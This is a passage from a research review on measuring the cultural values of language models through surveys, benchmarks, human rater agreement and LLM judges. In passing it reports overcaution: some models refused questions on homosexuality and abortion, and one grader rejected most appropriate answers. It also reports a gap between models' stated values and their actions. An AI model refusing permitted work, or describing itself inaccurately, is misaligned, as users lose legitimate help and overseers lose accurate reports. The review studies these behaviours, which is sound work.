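| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |

The models are on the same side of the map but far apart. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma2-2B are about 6.4 units from each other, more than the 4.10 units Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. It is therefore fair to say that models have Western values on average, but this poorly describes where each model sits.

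The last column also shows that steady answers, though reliable, aren't necessarily a valid measure of cultural values. Qwen2.5-3B was the steadiest model overall, yet its position was too extreme to fit on the researchers' printed map. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, was the noisiest but landed almost exactly on the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad took from Tao and colleagues' GPT results.

The threshold of 1 is somewhat harsh because adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined effect if they are independent. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual formula for independent variation, would lower Gemma's ratio from 1.65 to about 1.17 and bring some pairs just above 1 below it. The "signal" also depends on which models the researchers included. If all 12 had shared a Western view of a question, they would have differed very little and the ratio would have been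 high, even though their shared view was clear. A high ratio therefore means that a model is hard to distinguish from the other models, but it doesn't prove that its answers are indistinguishable from those of, say, Egyptians.

Tone is a more serious problem because it can shift a model's whole position. Switching from neutral to friendly or combative instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Researchers who use only one tone can't know in advance whether their model is sensitive to it.

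Some models also refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, declined the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded both models from the map. These refusals matter because such sensitive questions distinguish cultures especially well. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can cause other problems. The researchers had asked about "the role of God" for this reason, and the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

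### The case for surveys

The main advantage of surveys is that real people have already answered them. The World Values Survey interviewed about 2,600 Americans and 3,000 Chinese in its latest round. There is no comparable record of how Americans and Chinese would answer the requests people type into a chatbot. Without one, a researcher can observe that a model gives blunt advice but can't tell whose values that advice resembles.

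Evidence also supports the map as a description of people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies have found similar dimensions and that these dimensions persist over time. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), self-expression values correlate at about 0.83 to 0.90 with measures of democracy. But these findings can't show that the same questions measure a language model's values, because some questions ask about national pride or signing petitions, and a model has no nationality and hasn't signed any petitions.

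Comparing survey answers across cultures is contentious even when the respondents are people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) points to the debate over measurement invariance, or whether a question measures the same thing everywhere. For example, signing a petition may show ordinary civic interest in Norway but considerable courage under a dictatorship.

Averaging can remove much of the random noise. If Gemma's ten repeated answers about God vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.62, their average has an uncertainty of 1.62 / √10, or about 0.5 points. Averaging over wordings also helps, and asking for probabilities seems to make wording matter less. Daryani and colleagues cite a finding that the probabilities models gave for survey answers correlated above 0.96 with those they gave after the questions were reworded. But the correlation could stay high even if rewording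 shifted every answer in the same direction. Combative instructions moved the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study an average of 0.51 units towards the secular end, and averaging over more combative prompts would not remove that shift.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, estimated how many samples are needed for a stable result. With four small models and 143 questions, one common measure of distance from human answers stabilized only after about 100 samples. Most of the earlier studies Libovický reviewed had used between one and ten.

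The results also depended on how the model generated its answers, a technical setting that many papers barely discuss. When Mistral 7B reasoned step by step and its answers could vary between runs, its mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, which is within the range Libovický found between Western countries. When the software always picked the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

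A model can match a population's average answers without matching how those answers relate to one another. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how answers to every pair of questions were related, across people in the survey and across repeated runs of each model. The patterns differed by 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but Mistral's differed from the American pattern by 1.62 in the same setup that had closely matched the averages. Mistral's answers were too strongly related to one another. These small models are now outdated, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat a hundred runs of a model as if they were separate respondents.

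### Do stated values predict what a model does?

A survey answer is most useful if it predicts how a model will behave when someone asks for help. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, across 12 countries and 11 areas of life. Each model first stated how far it agreed with a value, then separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In a scenario about work in India, one model rejected social power but then chose an action that included "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively" and enforcing its own deadlines.

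Models' statements conflicted with their choices in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues still describe the gap as substantial, because they measured agreement by F1 for the values that models rejected. These scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, where random answers would get about 0.3. The scores could be low even though conflicts were uncommon overall, because the models rejected few values. GPT-3.5's claim to reject a value was a poor guide to its choices. It rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it 1,385 times, while the reverse happened only 36 times.

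Some of the conflicts arise because the actions are poor tests of the values. In a scenario about religion in the United States, one model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support for them in every instance". Many loyal people would reject unwavering support. Delegating tasks at work is normal management and weak evidence of a desire for power. Choosing between two descriptions is also more like answering another questionnaire than doing something for a user.

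Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, came closer to ordinary use by taking 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In one question, the writer is unsure whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. An earlier study had linked the replies to ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues measured the probability that eight models with downloadable weights assigned to each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the values.

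Two versions of a standard values questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. But the questionnaire rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings from the replies. People's questionnaire results did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure things that are at least partly related.

One reason for the difference is that questionnaires make it obvious which values they are measuring. The models were good at identifying the value behind a questionnaire item (an average F1 of about 0.7) but very poor at identifying the value behind a realistic reply (0.09). A model that recognises a question about kindness can give the answer its training rewarded, but that answer may not influence its advice about the cinema.

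Song and colleagues also told models to answer as members of particular groups, such as older or right-wing people. On the longer questionnaire, the models' values shifted roughly as those groups differ in a European survey (an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match in direction). In the realistic replies, the similarity was −0.03. The researchers didn't test nationalities, but steering by country may have the same problem. A model told to answer as a Jordanian might fill in a survey convincingly and still give its usual advice.

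The correlation between questionnaires and replies varied from about 0.7 for Qwen2.5-72B to slightly below zero for Qwen3-30B, so questionnaires may describe some models better than others. The measure also covers only replies that the researchers supplied, and a model writing freely might produce different ones.

Models may also be describing AI assistants in general when they answer questions about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's statements about itself predicted its measured behaviour only weakly (+0.24), and less well than other models' statements about themselves did (+0.35). If the same is true of survey answers, the resemblance between models on the map may partly reflect a shared idea of what an assistant should say.

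## Can models detect values that are expressed only indirectly?

A model's own survey answers don't show whether it notices a user's values. A model that always gives secular answers about God might still infer that a user is devout from her story about a family funeral.

In one test, strong models from 2025 identified the values hidden in conversations about as well as people did, but a language model had written the conversations. The evidence from other kinds of text is less clear, partly because people often disagree about which value a remark expresses.

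### Conversations written around chosen values

In *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) built CQ-Bench, a benchmark of conversations based on statements from the World Values Survey and GlobalOpinions, a collection of international survey questions. They treat a cultural value as a statement plus an attitude towards it, such as "Work is a duty towards society" plus "agree". For most conversations, they drew five statements, gave each a random attitude, and told GPT-4o-mini to write a scene in which several characters share those attitudes without stating them. The scenes are set in ordinary places, such as a restaurant or an aeroplane.

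Models then checked and repaired each scene. GPT-4o looked for missing values and for characters who contradicted them, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote lines that stated a value too openly. In one draft, a character says that bribing voters "feels like a norm at this point". After revision, the character has heard rumours about voting and calls it "just part of the landscape". If GPT-4o still couldn't find a value after these repairs, the researchers removed that value from the answer key.

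In one conversation about animals, Harold is shocked that people use them for entertainment. The correct answer is that he disagrees with the statement that using animals in zoos and circuses is ethical. A small model identified the subject as animals and the environment, but it answered that Harold disagrees with a ban on hunting for sport, which he would probably support.

CQ-Bench has three tasks. In attitude detection, the model chooses the characters' attitude to a given statement. In value selection, it picks the correct values from a list of 15. In value extraction, it writes up to ten values without a list, and GPT-4o gives full, half or no credit for each value in the answer key. The table shows F1 for the first two tasks, with models reasoning step by step, and the share of values found for the third.

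| | Detecting attitudes | Selecting values | Extracting values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three people | 0.689 | 0.768 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.660 | 0.819 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.635 | 0.814 | 0.736 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.622 | 0.809 | 0.621 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.661 | 0.779 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.639 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.372 | 0.100 | not tested |

The three people read only 25 conversations, so small differences between them and the models mean little.

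The main difficulty in detecting attitudes was distinguishing shades of opinion, although this should be the easiest task because the model is given the topic. On conversations about social questions, o3-mini was right 91% of the time when it had to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Adding "neither agree nor disagree" as an option lowered this to 81%, and including conversations in which that was the correct answer lowered it to 70%. A lack of opinion is probably hard to convey through hints. Liu and colleagues concede that the model that wrote the conversations sometimes blurred these shades, so some of the errors are probably due to flaws in the conversations.

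They also trained four small models on o3-mini's written reasoning about 500 examples. Scores rose by more than 10% overall but fell slightly on ethical questions. Llama-3.2-3B slightly outperformed o3-mini at detecting political and religious attitudes. But the training may have taught the models more about doing the task than about understanding people. Before training, a model might mention alcohol several times in its reasoning and then select no value about alcohol. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the training and the test conversations, so the small models may have learned the patterns it uses to imply values.

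### What a planted value can show

The same doubt applies to the whole benchmark, since a high score may partly measure how well one model recovers the values another model wrote into the conversations. GPT-4o-mini selected the values in its own conversations much less accurately than people did, which is evidence against the idea that a model easily reads its own hints. But different models learn from similar text, so they may share stereotypes of how a religious or distrustful person talks.

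The checking procedure also favours models. If GPT-4o missed a hint that people would have caught, the procedure removed the value from the answer key. CQ-Bench therefore can't reveal the cases that matter most here, where a human listener understands and a model doesn't.

People checked 50 of the conversations and confirmed 98.2% of the values that GPT-4o had marked as present, so few values in the key are likely to be missing from the text. This doesn't show that real people would hint at their values in this way, or that the characters hold no other values. The wrong options in value selection are random, so a conversation may well support one of them. Human checkers agreed much less with GPT-4o about whether all the characters shared an attitude (kappa 0.3). They rejected about one in eight of the attitudes that GPT-4o considered consistent.

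A more basic limitation is that the characters' attitudes are random and belong to no particular community. A character called Raj may disagree with one called Alice, but nothing connects his opinion to a place or a tradition. CQ-Bench therefore tests whether a model can infer opinions, but it provides little evidence of whether the model knows how Iranians or Finns hint at theirs.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) ties the hints to six cultures, including Afghan and Maori, and tests whether models act on them. Its 60 personas each follow some of their culture's norms and avoid others. A model reads a persona's earlier conversations, which might show her deferring to her elders, and then answers a real question from a health forum. GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that the personas followed, compared with 3.5% without the earlier conversations. It accommodated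 22.2% when the researchers stated the norms outright, so failing to infer them was only part of the problem.

These percentages may be too harsh, because good medical advice needn't address every norm on a checklist. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and it agreed with one human annotator only 64% of the time and with the other only 62%.

### Values in arguments and debates

Using text that people wrote avoids planted hints, but someone has to decide which values it expresses. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes one such collection, Touché23-ValueEval, which contains 9,324 arguments labelled for 54 values. People probably reveal their values more openly when arguing a case than when chatting over dinner.

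The right label can be unclear even when there are few to choose from. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two models jointly chose one of ten values as the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and two people then labelled each text independently. At least one person agreed with the models on 95% of the texts, but both did on only 61%. The two people chose the same value as each other 62% of the time (kappa 0.58), which suggests that many texts could reasonably be given more than one label.

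People can agree more when the task is designed differently. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 between two people who judged whether a text endorses, discourages or merely discusses a value. A grader built from two GPT-4.1 models agreed less with human annotators, at about 0.62.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo for *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. Four models, prompted in English and Chinese, classified each statement by which of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions it concerned. The models then scored what agreeing with the statement would reveal, on a scale from −2 to +2 with no zero. For example, agreeing that "Organ donation should be mandatory" scores −2 on individualism, because it puts the group first.

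Four people from the United States and Europe checked a sample of 56 statements. They confirmed the models' choice of dimension about 95% of the time, then scored the statements themselves. The table compares the average difference between two people's scores with the difference between the people's median score and the models'.

| | Between two people | People's median and models' median |
|---|---:|---:|
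| Power distance | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Individualism | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Achievement and success | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Indulgence | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The models seem closer to people than people are to one another, but the comparison isn't fair, because a median smooths out individual differences. Suppose four people score a statement −1, 1, 1 and 2. Pairs of them differ by 1.5 on average, but each person is on average only 0.75 from the group's median of 1. A fairer test would compare one model with one person, or the median of one group of people with that of another. Where people differ by more than 1 on average, some of them disagreed about the direction of the value and not only its strength, because two scores with the same sign can differ by at most 1.

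This is understandable, because people can support the same policy for different reasons. Negru and colleagues treat support for banning unpaid internships as a rejection of hierarchy, but someone might support the ban just because they think work deserves pay. None of the four annotators came from China, although the study compared American and Chinese values.

In that comparison, the same four models labeled the statements and said whether they agreed with them, so their own labels helped determine how their answers were interpreted. The two American and two Chinese models followed the national patterns, but this result covers only the statements on which the two groups had disagreed. Across all the relevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 often looked more American than Chinese.

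### Consensus and pluralism

A model that filters posts or grades answers also has to judge whether the values in a text are acceptable, and cultures differ on what is acceptable. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the standard by issue. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional and then whether it is a matter of consensus or pluralism.

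- **Consensus** means that law, science or accepted ethics settles the matter within that scope, as with protecting children's rights. An appropriate answer clearly takes the accepted side, makes no excuses for wrongdoing and doesn't mislead by selecting facts.
- **Pluralism** means that people reach opposite conclusions because of their beliefs or interests, as with the merits of different political systems. An appropriate answer respects local law and culture, covers at least two mainstream views and doesn't push one of them.

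On either kind of issue, an answer fails if even one sentence contains an invented fact, an offensive comparison, an insult or dangerous advice.

The distinction is useful because balance can be a fault. An answer that weighs both sides of whether women should be allowed to work treats a basic right as an open question. But deciding which questions are settled is also a value judgement. The guidelines give local written law as an example of regional consensus, so a law that persecutes a minority could qualify as consensus unless annotators treated the issue as one of global human rights.

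The X-Value benchmark has 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. The questions come from sites such as Reddit and Zhihu, and models, some without safety restrictions, wrote many of the answers. Two native speakers of each language labelled its items, and a third resolved disagreements. The researchers replaced items when the disagreement couldn't be resolved. Each label therefore reflects agreement among a few speakers of one language rather than across cultures, and the benchmark leaves out the most contested cases.

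Models also influenced the labels. To pass quality control, annotators had to reject more than 95% of a set of answers that three models had unanimously rejected. If annotators accepted an answer but at least four of five models rejected it, they had to look at it again. Answers that annotators had rejected got no such review, so the procedure could only make the labels stricter.

### Where models misjudge

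Chen and colleagues tested ten models with two sets of instructions. The short version defined consensus and pluralism, while the detailed one covered each of the annotators' checks separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models. The figure before each arrow is for the short instructions, and the figure after it is for the detailed ones.

| | All answers | Appropriate answers | Inappropriate answers |
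|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 → 82.6 | 93.9 → 78.0 | 56.9 → 85.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2 → 81.7 | 89.5 → 57.8 | 68.9 → 94.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 69.7 → 81.5 | 97.0 → 87.7 | 54.9 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.8 → 74.5 | 92.3 → 36.9 | 57.5 → 94.9 |

These figures imply that about 65% of the answers in X-Value are inappropriate. A model that rejected everything would score about 65%, not far below most models' scores with the short instructions. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 came close to rejecting everything, including nearly two-thirds of the appropriate answers.

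With detailed instructions, the ten models averaged 82% on political power and 77% on gender equality and human rights. Averages by language ranged from 75% in Vietnamese to 85% in Arabic and Thai. The English average was only 78%, so a shortage of training text can't be the main reason for the differences. Each language has its own questions and annotators, and either could explain them.

Claude Opus 4.6 did badly at grading answers to Urdu questions about gender, such as "Would the system improve if women were removed from jobs?" It often treated these questions as matters of pluralism and gave answers that defended women's rights a failing grade for leaving out conservative religious arguments. GPT-5.4 did much the same with Spanish answers about reproductive rights, which the annotators considered settled in Spain. Many Spaniards might disagree, so the annotators' label is easier to dispute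 there than in the Urdu case.

Gemini 3 Flash graded too leniently in its weakest areas. One Japanese question called elderly people a scourge who drain social security, and the answer began by saying there was "some merit to this view". The annotators failed the answer for that opening, regardless of what followed, but Gemini passed it. In ordinary Japanese conversation, such a phrase may be a polite way to begin disagreeing. Gemini may have missed an endorsement, or the annotators may have taken a polite phrase too literally.

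The annotators' standards also seem to have varied between languages. In Indonesian, they failed answers about indigenous forests for not citing national law, and Qwen-3.5-Plus lost marks for accepting those answers. In Urdu, Claude Opus 4.6 lost marks for requiring answers to cite Islamic or local law, which the annotators did not require.

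## How far do people agree on what is culturally appropriate?

Researchers usually check an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. This check is reliable only to the extent that people agree with one another. When people from one country judge whether something suits their culture, their agreement ranges from nearly perfect to little better than chance. Two groups can also disagree with each other even when the members of each group agree among themselves.

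### Disagreement within one community

In *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), local raters in six parts of Asia judged models' replies to questions about pictures. One question is "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so a reply that recommends the gift is safe but culturally inappropriate. Three people rated each reply. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India.

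This doesn't show that Bangladeshis agree more than Indians do, because the research teams recruited raters and combined their verdicts in different ways. In Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may be part of the reason, but the raters also differed. A vendor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine members of the research team, mostly graduate students, rated the Korean ones. Agreement was high in Singapore, perhaps partly because the raters were a narrow group. They spoke Malay or Tamil and included no Chinese Singaporeans, who make up most of the population.

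Moderate agreement is common in this kind of work. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers per country rated test items for cultural sensitivity, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50. Agreement can also be low outside questions of culture. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed nine computer science students' ratings of how readable some Java code was and found an alpha of only 0.23.

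Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, try to separate several possible causes of low agreement. Raters may lose concentration or interpret the item differently, and a form that demands a single answer can also create disagreement. Suppose two raters both think that a message to an uncle could pass as either friendly or too familiar. If they must choose, one may tick "appropriate" and the other "inappropriate", although they hold the same opinion. Letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable would reveal that they agree. Asking the same people again a month later would help to detect lapses, since someone who reverses a verdict for no reason probably wasn't expressing a firm norm.

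Differences between regions can also look like noise when researchers treat a country as one group. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) presents *INDICA*, a set of questions about everyday life in India. The researchers put all 611 questions to five people from each of five regions. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five people agreed, which happened in only 53% of the 3,055 combinations of region and question. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those (39%).

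That 39% is probably too low, because the researchers counted partial matches as disagreement. They treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different fabrics for a celebration, and "jewelry" in the North and "bangles" in the South as different gifts to new parents. Other answers clearly differed. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in Central India named kite flying and people in the South named jallikattu, a sport with bulls. If a test's answer key came from three raters in Chennai, a model could be marked wrong for an answer that is correct in Bhopal.

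### Two groups that contradict each other

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VOIR DIRE to test whose judgement a model follows when cultures disagree. It has 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese, each with a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues give the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, rated every image.

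Raters within each group agreed well, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' ratings of the same image differed by 1.77 points on average and had a correlation of −0.12. Both groups could tell which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its merits rather than its content.

The correlation was negative largely because each group preferred its own culture's images. American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within narrower sets of images, the correlation between the groups was weakly positive, ranging from 0.04 to 0.39.

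Kappa between the two groups was also below zero, which means that they agreed less than they would have by chance. Lee and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same image / average squared difference between ratings paired at random)

An invented example with two pictures shows how this can become negative.

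| | Americans | Chinese raters | Average of both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American picnic | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chinese picnic | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The groups differ by 2 points on each picture, so the average squared difference is 4. Pairing every American rating with every Chinese one, whatever the picture, gives squared differences of 4, 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 4/2.5 = −0.6. The negative value means that the groups' ratings of the same picture are further apart than ratings paired at random.

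Now suppose that a judge model gives exactly the average ratings, 4 and 3. Its kappa with the pooled ratings is 1, and a paper could report that it agrees completely with humans. But its kappa is 0.6 with the Americans and −1 with the Chinese raters, because it rates the American picnic higher. Averaging has favoured the group with the stronger preference, which in VOIR DIRE was also the Americans, so the average is not a neutral standard. Anyone who reports a single figure for "agreement with humans" has therefore chosen whose opinion counts, perhaps without noticing.

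### Whose side do the models take?

Lee and colleagues had six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three Chinese models, rate the images. The highest kappa between a model and a group of people was 0.27, for the group that the models matched better. This is higher than the kappa between the two groups of people, but a model can achieve that by agreeing more with one group, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese raters. The table shows the average difference in points.

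| | Models and Americans | Models and Chinese raters | Americans and Chinese raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

The models' ratings were slightly closer to those of the American raters on American images and much closer to those of the Chinese raters on Chinese images. This seems to reflect general leniency more than a preference for China, since a model that rates nearly everything highly will agree most with the more lenient group. The models gave a 1 or a 2 only 6% to 16% of the time, and their average ratings of American and Chinese images differed by just 0.16 points.

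Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models rate generously but argue that this doesn't fully explain their cultural lean. When told to answer as Americans, five of the six models still rated Chinese images more like the Chinese raters than the American ones. But even with this instruction, the models gave a 2 or lower to at most 27% of the images that Americans rated that low, so generosity could also explain the remaining lean. Showing the models five images with human ratings didn't help either. Even when those ratings came from Americans, the models' ratings of Chinese images moved slightly further from the Americans'.

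VOIR DIRE also doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because Lee and colleagues chose items to divide the two groups. For example, they dropped a picture of instant noodles because both groups rated it similarly. Even in the final set, the groups agreed on 266 of the 626 images, both rating them clearly high or both clearly low. The form may also have exaggerated the differences. Raters had to place each image on a scale from Chinese to American and guess whether someone from the other culture would understand their rating, and people who have just been thinking about their nationality may judge a lunch differently than usual.

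A much larger survey found broad agreement about everyday manners. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour were in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library or kissing in a job interview. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Societies that put more weight on individual freedom and care than on purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, but the order from most to least acceptable was similar nearly everywhere.

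The survey used convenience samples with an average age of 27. Many participants were students, who may resemble one another across countries. The situations were also broad. People may agree that eating in a restaurant is fine but disagree about who should pay, or whether a guest should accept the first offer of food. The survey is good evidence that people share many basic norms, but weak evidence about the subtler cases that tests of implied meaning tend to use.

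### Judging an AI's behaviour in 12 countries

People may also disagree about whether an AI system has done anything wrong. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five for each of 12 countries, to judge whether an AI showed behaviours such as political bias or encouraging a user's delusions. The study covered 11 questions about what counts as such behaviour, including whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it.

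Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 31 short scenes for each country. In a scene for the Philippines, a user attributes an illness to usog, a folk explanation of sickness. The AI rejects this and names medical causes first, but helps the user keep a record for a doctor that includes the visit the user blames. Raters said whether the AI showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. Each option came with a reason Claude had written.

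Only one of the 11 questions had the same majority answer in all 12 countries. On scenes that invoked a stereotype, raters for Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the AI had shown bias, while the majority for every other country said it had done so partly or not at all. Ayad and colleagues take the results as proof that people in different cultures interpret the same behaviour differently.

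But each country's raters saw only the scenes written for that country. Claude may have put a cruder stereotype into the Pakistani scenes than into the German ones, in which case the stricter verdict would reflect the text rather than a difference between the raters. Having all 60 people also judge some shared scenes would have separated the two explanations.

Chance may account for some of the differences too. Each country's majority on a question rests on about 14 answers, from five people who each judged two or three scenes. Suppose people in every country had a 60% chance of saying yes. With 15 independent answers per country, the majority would say yes in any one country 79% of the time, but in all 12 countries only 6% of the time. If the chance of saying yes were 70%, all 12 majorities would say yes 54% of the time. On a question that divides people everywhere, small samples would therefore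 usually produce different national majorities even if the countries didn't differ.

Raters were divided within countries. The average weighted kappa was 0.28, ranging from 0.54 for Nigeria and 0.52 for Egypt to 0.13 for India and 0.10 for France. The five raters in each country read the same scenes, so differences between scenes can't explain their disagreement, though some countries may have had more ambiguous scenes than others. Agreement in France was so low that the "French view" of these scenes was probably often the view of whichever three raters agreed.

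Ayad and colleagues also compared four judge models with each country's majority. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.633 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.631. The models agreed with people most in the countries where people agreed most with one another, notably Nigeria. They could do so without understanding Nigerians especially well, because a majority of four or five out of five is more stable than a bare majority, and clearly written scenes are easier for both people and models to judge.

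The judges' 0.63 and the raters' 0.28 don't show that models judge better than people, because the first figure compares models with a majority and the second compares individuals with one another. Negru and colleagues' study of debate statements has the same mismatch. A fairer method leaves out one rater at a time and compares that person with the combined verdict of the others. When He and colleagues did this on three sets of ratings of software texts, the best judge model from each original study did worse overall than the person left out. Ayad and colleagues report no such comparison, so we don't know whether their judges would match the Nigerian raters' majority better than a sixth Nigerian rater would.

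### Reporting disagreement, and what it costs

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each reference pool separately. A developer making an assistant for users in China could then ignore the American figure. For an assistant that serves both countries, the developer would have to decide openly which mistakes matter more. Separate reporting makes judges harder to rank, because one may be best for American users and another for Chinese users. It also multiplies the cost of recruitment and can make national differences look more reliable than they are. With only five raters per pool, a report should give the agreement within each pool next to the judge's score.

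Another option is to keep the distribution of answers, so that an item's label is "60% of raters found this rude". A judge would then lose marks for being confident about a disputed reply. Guerdan and colleagues show that this can change which judge looks best. In a test with toxic comments and five commercial models, the judge chosen by the usual single-label method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. The test didn't concern cultural norms, but toxicity raises a similar problem, since whether a comment is offensive can depend on who reads it.

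The main drawback of a distribution is that it requires many more raters. If three out of five people find a reply rude, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the population runs from about 23% to 88%. About 100 people would narrow it to roughly 10 points either way. Ayad and colleagues paid $3,022.50 for the 1,860 labels in their main study, or about $1.60 each. At that rate, 100 raters for each of their 372 scenes would cost around $60,000, before any pilot studies. Even with a distribution, someone still has to decide what a model should do, such as whether it may tell a joke that 60% of people find rude.

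Researchers can also recruit by region and community. Parrish and colleagues suggest sampling Indian states, or communities within Singapore, separately. This would catch differences like those in INDICA, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five regions, two age groups and two sexes make 20 groups, so 100 raters would leave only five people in each, too few to describe any group well. Recruiting online may be cheap, but it misses people who don't use recruitment platforms, and they may be the ones who keep older customs.

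Researchers must also decide who counts as a member of a culture. Madhusudan and colleagues required people to have spent most of their lives in their region, while Ayad and colleagues accepted anyone with a national or ethnic tie to the country. The looser rule makes recruitment easier, but results from TaarofBench suggest it could change the standard. Heritage speakers of Persian in that study met the expected behaviour less often than native speakers but more often than non-Iranians.

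A cheaper compromise is to have a few people rate everything and recruit more only for the items they dispute. Only the extra raters should then provide the human baseline. Including the first group's ratings would make people look less consistent than they are, because the researchers picked those items for that group's disagreement. He et al. found that this kind of selection can make even an ordinary human rater, put in the judge's place, appear to outperform the others.

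## How closely do automated scores match human scores?

LLM judges agree well with human raters in some studies and badly in others, and agreement can vary between communities even with the same judge and instructions. Judges tend to do better when they can check an answer against a written norm than when they must rely on their own knowledge of the culture, but this doesn't explain every result. A judge can also rank answers much as people do while scoring most of them too high.

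### The right order with the wrong scores

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 59 open questions about Igbo life in Nigeria to eight models, in English and in Igbo. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. The models answered each question in a few sentences. A linguist who speaks Igbo natively then scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four measures: cultural accuracy, depth of cultural detail, language quality, and whether the answer suited the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, scored the other seven models' answers on the same measures. In total, 1,238 answers received both sets of scores.

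| | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Same score (%) | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 59.8 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Depth | 0.05 | 0.51 | 59.9 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Language quality | 1.49 | 1.58 | 90.9 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Suitability | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22.1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

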